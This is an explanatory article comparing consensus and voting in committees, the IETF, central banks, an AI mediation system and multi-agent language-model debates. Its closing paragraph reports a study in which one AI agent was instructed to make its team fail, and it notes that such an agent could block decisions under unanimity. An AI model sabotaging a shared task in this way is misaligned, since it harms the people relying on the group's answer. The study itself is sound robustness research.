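In sociocracy, a management system that the Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed at his family's company, a decision requires consent, which means that no member has a reasoned objection to it. A finance head who merely prefers a January launch can't block an October one, but the engineering head can, because selling uncertified filters would harm the company. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a reason. If the chair decides, members can block a proposal only when the chair accepts their reasons.

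The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) uses rough consensus, under which a group has to address every objection but doesn't have to change its choice to satisfy each one. For example, an engineer may object that one protocol is clumsier than another. The others may agree but still prefer the clumsier one because they already have working code for something similar and think an untested protocol is riskier. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the engineer still disagrees, and the engineer can appeal.

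Rough consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people support each side. If 100 participants support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no rough consensus until somebody answers the five. If a few experts have already answered an objection and the objector gets 100 colleagues to send messages repeating it, Resnick argues that the chair can still go ahead, provided the newcomers have nothing to add. This helps stop people from swinging a decision by recruiting supporters, which is a real danger in the IETF because it has no formal membership and so no list of voters. Participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can hear roughly where the room stands without counting heads. Resnick thinks the hum should start a discussion rather than end it.

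Rough consensus relies heavily on the chair's judgment. Two chairs could hear the same discussion and disagree about whether the group had answered an objection, so rough consensus is not strictly an aggregation rule. It probably suits the IETF because engineers can often check whether an answer is right. It would be harder to apply when a department head objects that a plan will eliminate her staff's jobs, because everyone may understand her objection and still have no answer to it.

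In systemic consensing, a group chooses the option with the least total resistance. Members score every option, including the status quo, from 0 (no resistance) to 10 (strong resistance). Siegfried Schrotta and Erich Visotschnig began developing the method in Graz, Austria, in 1982.

| Member | October launch | January launch | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Sales | 0 | 4 | 10 |
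| Marketing | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Operations | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Engineering | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Total resistance | 14 | 10 | 40 |

The committee chooses January. Subtracting each score from 10 turns resistance into support, which gives January 40 points, October 36 and no launch 10. The method is therefore the same as score voting, in which the option with the highest total wins, and members can exaggerate in the same way. If the sales head gave January a 10 instead of a 4, January's total resistance would rise to 16 and October would win, even though the engineering head gave October the maximum resistance score. Systemic consensing is good at finding options that few people mind, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone consents.

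### What a veto costs

Unanimity is hard to reach even when each member is likely to agree. If each of twelve members independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, all twelve accept it with probability 0.9¹², or 28%. The chance that the proposal passes rises to 66% if the committee can go ahead despite one objector, and to 89% if it can go ahead despite two. For an even chance that all twelve accept, each would have to accept with probability of about 0.94.

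Consensus is usually easier to reach than these figures suggest, because members who have read the same report or talked to each other tend to accept the same proposals. If amendments raise each member's probability of accepting from 0.9 to 0.97, the chance that all twelve accept rises from 28% to 69%. But a change that satisfies one member may upset another, and every round of amendments takes time. A committee that can't amend the proposal is left with the unanimity rule, which has a high rate of omission errors that strategic voting only partly reduces.

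A veto also favours whatever happens by default. Suppose each of twelve managers would independently vote to keep the company's advertising agency with probability 0.9. If renewing the contract requires everyone's agreement, the company keeps the agency 28% of the time. If the contract renews automatically and ending it requires everyone's agreement, the company almost always keeps the agency. A committee that decides by consensus should therefore choose its defaults carefully, for example by giving policies an end date so that one member can't preserve an outdated policy for ever.

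Members can also use a veto to bargain. Suppose a project would gain each of five departments €20,000, and all five heads must agree to it. The engineering head could refuse unless each of the other four departments pays hers €15,000. Each would still be €5,000 better off, so they might pay. If four votes were enough, they could go ahead without her agreement. If the finance head makes the same demand, the remaining three departments would each have to pay €30,000 for a gain of €20,000. They would refuse, and the company could lose a project that benefits every department.

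Holding out is also risky for the person who does it. The engineering head loses €20,000 if her colleagues call her bluff, and they may remember her demand when she next needs their agreement. A holdout is most dangerous to the group when the decision is a one-off or the holdout cares little about the project. Resnick says the IETF does not require full consensus because one person could keep saying no indefinitely.

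### The case for consensus

The clearest argument for consensus is that it protects minorities. Suppose a reorganisation would bring three departments €10,000 each and cost two others €40,000 each. A majority would approve it, although the company would lose €50,000 overall. Under consensus, either losing department could veto it. A department could also veto a reorganisation that brought three departments €40,000 each and cost two others €10,000 each, but the winners could pay each loser €15,000 to agree and still gain €30,000 each. If departments can easily compensate each other and nobody holds out for more, consensus approves the projects that benefit the company as a whole and blocks those that don't. Many companies don't let departments trade budgets like this, so consensus would also block some of their good projects.

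Another argument for consensus is that dealing with objections produces better proposals. In the IETF example, the five participants who warn about congestion may save the other 100 from a serious mistake, whereas a vote would record only that they lost. Resnick, a practitioner drawing on the IETF's experience rather than a controlled comparison, judges that voting leads people to game the system and produces worse technical results.

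There is some experimental evidence that requiring everyone's agreement makes discussion more thorough. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington describe mock juries of twelve who watched the same filmed murder trial and needed eight, ten or twelve votes for a verdict. Juries that needed all twelve votes talked longer and covered more of the evidence, but failed to reach a verdict more often. But more thorough discussion doesn't always lead to better decisions. In Blinder and Morgan's games, groups did about equally well under majority rule and unanimity.

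Supporters also expect people to carry out a decision more willingly if they have agreed to it, which would reduce the need for monitoring and enforcement. This is plausible if the agreement is real, especially when a plan depends on a department that would have lost the vote. Testing it would require following decisions for months, which neither the jury study nor Blinder and Morgan's games did.

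### False consensus

A committee reaches a false consensus when members stop objecting without having changed their minds. Suppose three of five members doubt a proposal, but each has a 30% chance of speaking up. There is a 34% chance that nobody does, in which case the minutes record unanimous support. The Abilene paradox is an extreme case, named after a story about a family who take a long, hot trip to Abilene, Texas, because each wrongly believes that the others want to go.

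Resnick describes two other ways agreement can mislead a chair. Members may give in because they no longer have the energy to argue. Or two people who each see a serious flaw in the other's proposal may agree to drop their objections, and the group adopts both flaws. In either case, he thinks the chair should make the group answer the objection, even if the person who raised it no longer wants to discuss it. He also warns that a group doesn't have a useful consensus if nobody objects to a proposal but nobody much likes it.

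Problems like these help explain why parliamentary practice moved towards majority voting. *Robert's Rules of Order*, an American manual on running meetings, warns that requiring near unanimity "can become a form of tyranny in itself". Members don't want to oppose the leadership or seem to obstruct unity, so they let through decisions that satisfy nobody and for which nobody takes responsibility. According to the manual, the British House of Lords changed from consensus to majority voting partly in recognition of this problem.

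Majority voting makes it easier to disagree openly, because a member can vote no without holding up everyone else. It also gives the majority less reason to address the objection. Resnick adds that when a group settles a difficult argument by majority, people take sides sooner in the next one. A committee can get some of the benefits of both methods by seeking consensus first and voting if that fails, as long as members know when the vote will come. Otherwise, a majority that expects to win may wait for the vote.

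Some economists think central banks suffer from false consensus. Blanchflower and Levin (2023), in *Diverse Views in Monetary Policy*, point out that the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to leave its policy unchanged in September 2008, shortly after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. By early October, the Federal Reserve and other major central banks were making coordinated emergency rate cuts. Blanchflower and Levin also count only two dissents at the committee's 16 meetings in 2021 and 2022. Blanchflower has a personal stake in the argument, since he was the lone dissenter at the Bank of England warning of the coming crisis. A unanimous mistake doesn't prove that anyone kept quiet, because all the members may have believed the same misleading forecasts.

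### How central banks really decide

Most central-bank committees can decide by majority vote, but their chairs often want broader support. According to *The Role of the Chairman*, a chair proposes only what can win a clear majority, partly to protect the committee's credibility. A chair's record of successful proposals is therefore poor evidence of the chair's power.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, fitted four models of committee decision-making to actual interest-rate decisions. Under the simple-majority model, the committee chooses the median member's preferred rate. Under the dictator model, it chooses the chair's. Under the agenda-setting model, the chair makes the only proposal, and a majority must prefer it to the current rate. Under the consensus model, any change to the rate needs more than a simple majority.

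A simplified example shows how the models' predictions differ. Suppose five members want rates of 2.00%, 2.25%, 2.50%, 2.75% and 3.00%, and the chair is the one who wants 3.00%. Each member supports any rate that is at least as close to their preferred rate as the current rate is. In the consensus model, assume that the committee changes the rate by a quarter of a percentage point at a time and that each change needs four votes.

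| Current rate | Simple majority | Chair as dictator | Chair sets the agenda | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50% | 2.50% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 2.25% |
| 2.25% | 2.50% | 3.00% | 2.75% | 2.25% |
| 2.75% | 2.50% | 3.00% | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| 3.50% | 2.50% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 2.75% |

Under simple majority or a dictator, the current rate does not affect the new one. Under consensus, the committee stops cutting at 2.75% and stops raising at 2.25%, because only three members would support going further. If the current rate is between those two, the committee leaves it unchanged. Committees with identical views can therefore settle on different rates if they start from different ones, and this dependence on the starting rate helps to distinguish the models.

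The consensus model fitted best for all five central banks in the study, which were those of Canada, England, the euro area, Sweden and the United States. This is good evidence that the committees were slower to change rates than a simple majority would have been. It is weaker evidence that they decided by consensus, because members who were reluctant to change rates could produce a similar pattern without a consensus requirement.

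Riboni and Ruge-Murcia later called their own assumption of a supermajority "ad hoc" and looked for a better explanation. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (2020) models a chair who makes the first proposal to a committee that decides by majority. If the committee rejects it, the median member may get to make a counter-proposal. If the probability of that is zero, the chair can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it is close to one, the median member gets nearly everything he or she wants. At intermediate probabilities, the chair proposes the rate closest to his or her preference that the median member will accept, and the results look like those of the consensus model.

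The model with an intermediate chance fitted the Federal Reserve's decisions between 1974 and 2008 better than a dictator model did under each of the five chairs. In this model, the chair's proposals always pass because the chair designs them to, and no chair can move far from the median view. The voting record probably understates disagreement. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia cite a finding that members dissented less after 1993, when they learned that the public would be able to read their deliberations after five years.

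A change of law in Israel made it possible to compare a committee with a single decision-maker. Until 2011, the governor of the Bank of Israel took advice but set interest rates alone. A committee of six then took over, deciding by majority vote, with the governor breaking ties. In *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking*, Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2016) studied 257 decisions from 1995 to 2015 and found that the committee changed rates less often and by smaller amounts.

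The same governor, Stanley Fischer, served before and after the change, so a new governor can't explain the difference. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni also estimated what the committee would have done in the economic conditions the governor had faced, and what the governor would have done in the committee's. They concluded that the economy couldn't fully explain the difference either. At least one member dissented at 16 of the committee's 51 meetings, so it was not hiding all its disagreements. A committee can therefore favour the status quo without giving anyone a veto. The study leaves open whether this caution helped or harmed the Israeli economy.

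### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported using AI to draft statements that a divided group could agree on. Tessler and colleagues described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair public discussion can lead people to agree. It worked as follows:

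1. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model used the opinions to draft several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, given what that member had written.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts.
5. The members ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
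6. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members ranked those too.

The voting rule was the Schulze method, which chooses the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, if there is one. If there is a majority cycle, it compares chains of pairwise victories by their weakest link. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups' views tended to converge afterwards. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the system would do against an experienced mediator.

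The system aimed for common ground but ended with a vote rather than a check for objections. If three members prefer draft A to draft B and the other two find A unacceptable, A still wins. Only the drafting can protect the minority, and the revised statements did take account of dissenting criticisms. Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on an action. A product committee might unanimously endorse a paragraph about balancing growth with caution and still not know whether to launch the air purifier.

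The Habermas Machine used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. More capable models have since taken on other roles in group decisions, such as leading the discussion in Córdova and colleagues' experiment. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied AI agents as ordinary members in a game where participants had to converge on shared descriptions. Groups without AI scored 0.695 on a measure of consensus. When one in eight members was an agent, the score was 8% higher. Consensus weakened with a larger share of agents, but recovered to 0.725 when three-quarters of the members were agents.

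In groups with few AI agents, the agents helped people agree with each other, while in groups with many, people moved towards the agents' views. Both kinds of group had similar agreement scores, so those scores alone can't show whose view prevailed. A company that adds AI agents to a committee would need to compare members' views before and after the discussion to find out.

### Voting and consensus among language models

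Developers who set several language-model agents to work on one question also have to choose how the agents settle on an answer. Consensus accounts for 20.6% of the methods of resolving a debate in the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026). Researchers can use these systems to compare voting with consensus repeatedly and inexpensively on questions with known answers, although the agents have no departments to protect and don't have to carry out the decision.

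*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three levels of consensus. Three agents, running on the same model but playing different experts, discussed each question. Under consensus, they stopped as soon as enough of them in a row agreed with the current answer. Under voting, they talked for three rounds and then voted. The table gives average scores for each kind of rule with a small model and a larger one, both from the Llama 3 family of 2024. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

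| Test | Small model, voting | Small model, consensus | Larger model, voting | Larger model, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
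| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for questions of knowledge and voting for reasoning. In their headline results, consensus led by 2.8 points on knowledge and voting led by 13.2 points on reasoning, but both figures come from the small model. The largest gap, on the murder mysteries, disappeared with the larger model. The small model had often failed to follow the instructions for that test under consensus, so the gap is weak evidence about which rule is better. Voting kept its lead on the reading test, but consensus did better on questions that the text didn't answer. Requiring agreement seems to have stopped agents from making up an answer.

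The agents were also quick to agree. On the general-knowledge test, all three agreed in the first round 60% of the time. Under approval voting, they often approved every answer, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision. Agreement among such agents is weak evidence that they have checked the answer. Having each agent draft its own answer before the discussion raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on the one reasoning test where Kaesberg and colleagues tried it. Private estimates can help a human committee in a similar way.

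Discussion may add little. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five AI agents with a majority vote on their first answers. With Qwen2.5, a small language model, a single agent averaged 72% across seven tests, the best form of debate 74% and majority voting 77%. All of voting's lead over debate came from one arithmetic test. On the other six, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%, so debate used more computing power for almost no gain.

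Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents learn only by counting each other's answers. Suppose each of five agents starts with a belief equivalent to seeing the right answer six times and a wrong one four times, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right. Each agent adds all five to its tally, which then averages nine right and six wrong, so its expected probability of answering correctly is still 0.6. Individual debates may move beliefs towards the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays the same, so the process is what mathematicians call a martingale.

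Whether debate helps depends largely on whether agents respond to reasons. In this model, a convincing proof has no more influence than a lucky guess, so the model rules out any benefit from debate by assumption. Average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round in the experiments, as the model predicts. Accuracy rose to about 83% when Choi and colleagues stopped agents from abandoning correct answers, but doing this requires already knowing the answers.

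More capable models may benefit more from having to agree. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three agents whether given articles of Japanese law supported a legal claim. With a model of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), consensus scored 88% and voting 85%. With an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, consensus scored 87% and voting 89%. The three sets of questions contained only 264 in total, so each gap amounts to ten questions or fewer. With the strongest model in the study, a single agent did at least as well as a group using either rule.

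Trying to agree can also waste expertise. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four agents from different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The teams discussed each question for four rounds, then chose an answer by majority vote. On five sets of difficult questions, they scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. Telling the team which member was the expert helped only a little, because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams compromised more and did worse.

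The same habit made the teams hard to sabotage. When the researchers instructed one agent to make its team fail, accuracy barely fell, because the others gave its views no more weight than they had given an expert's. Under a strict unanimity rule, that agent could have blocked a decision by refusing to agree.
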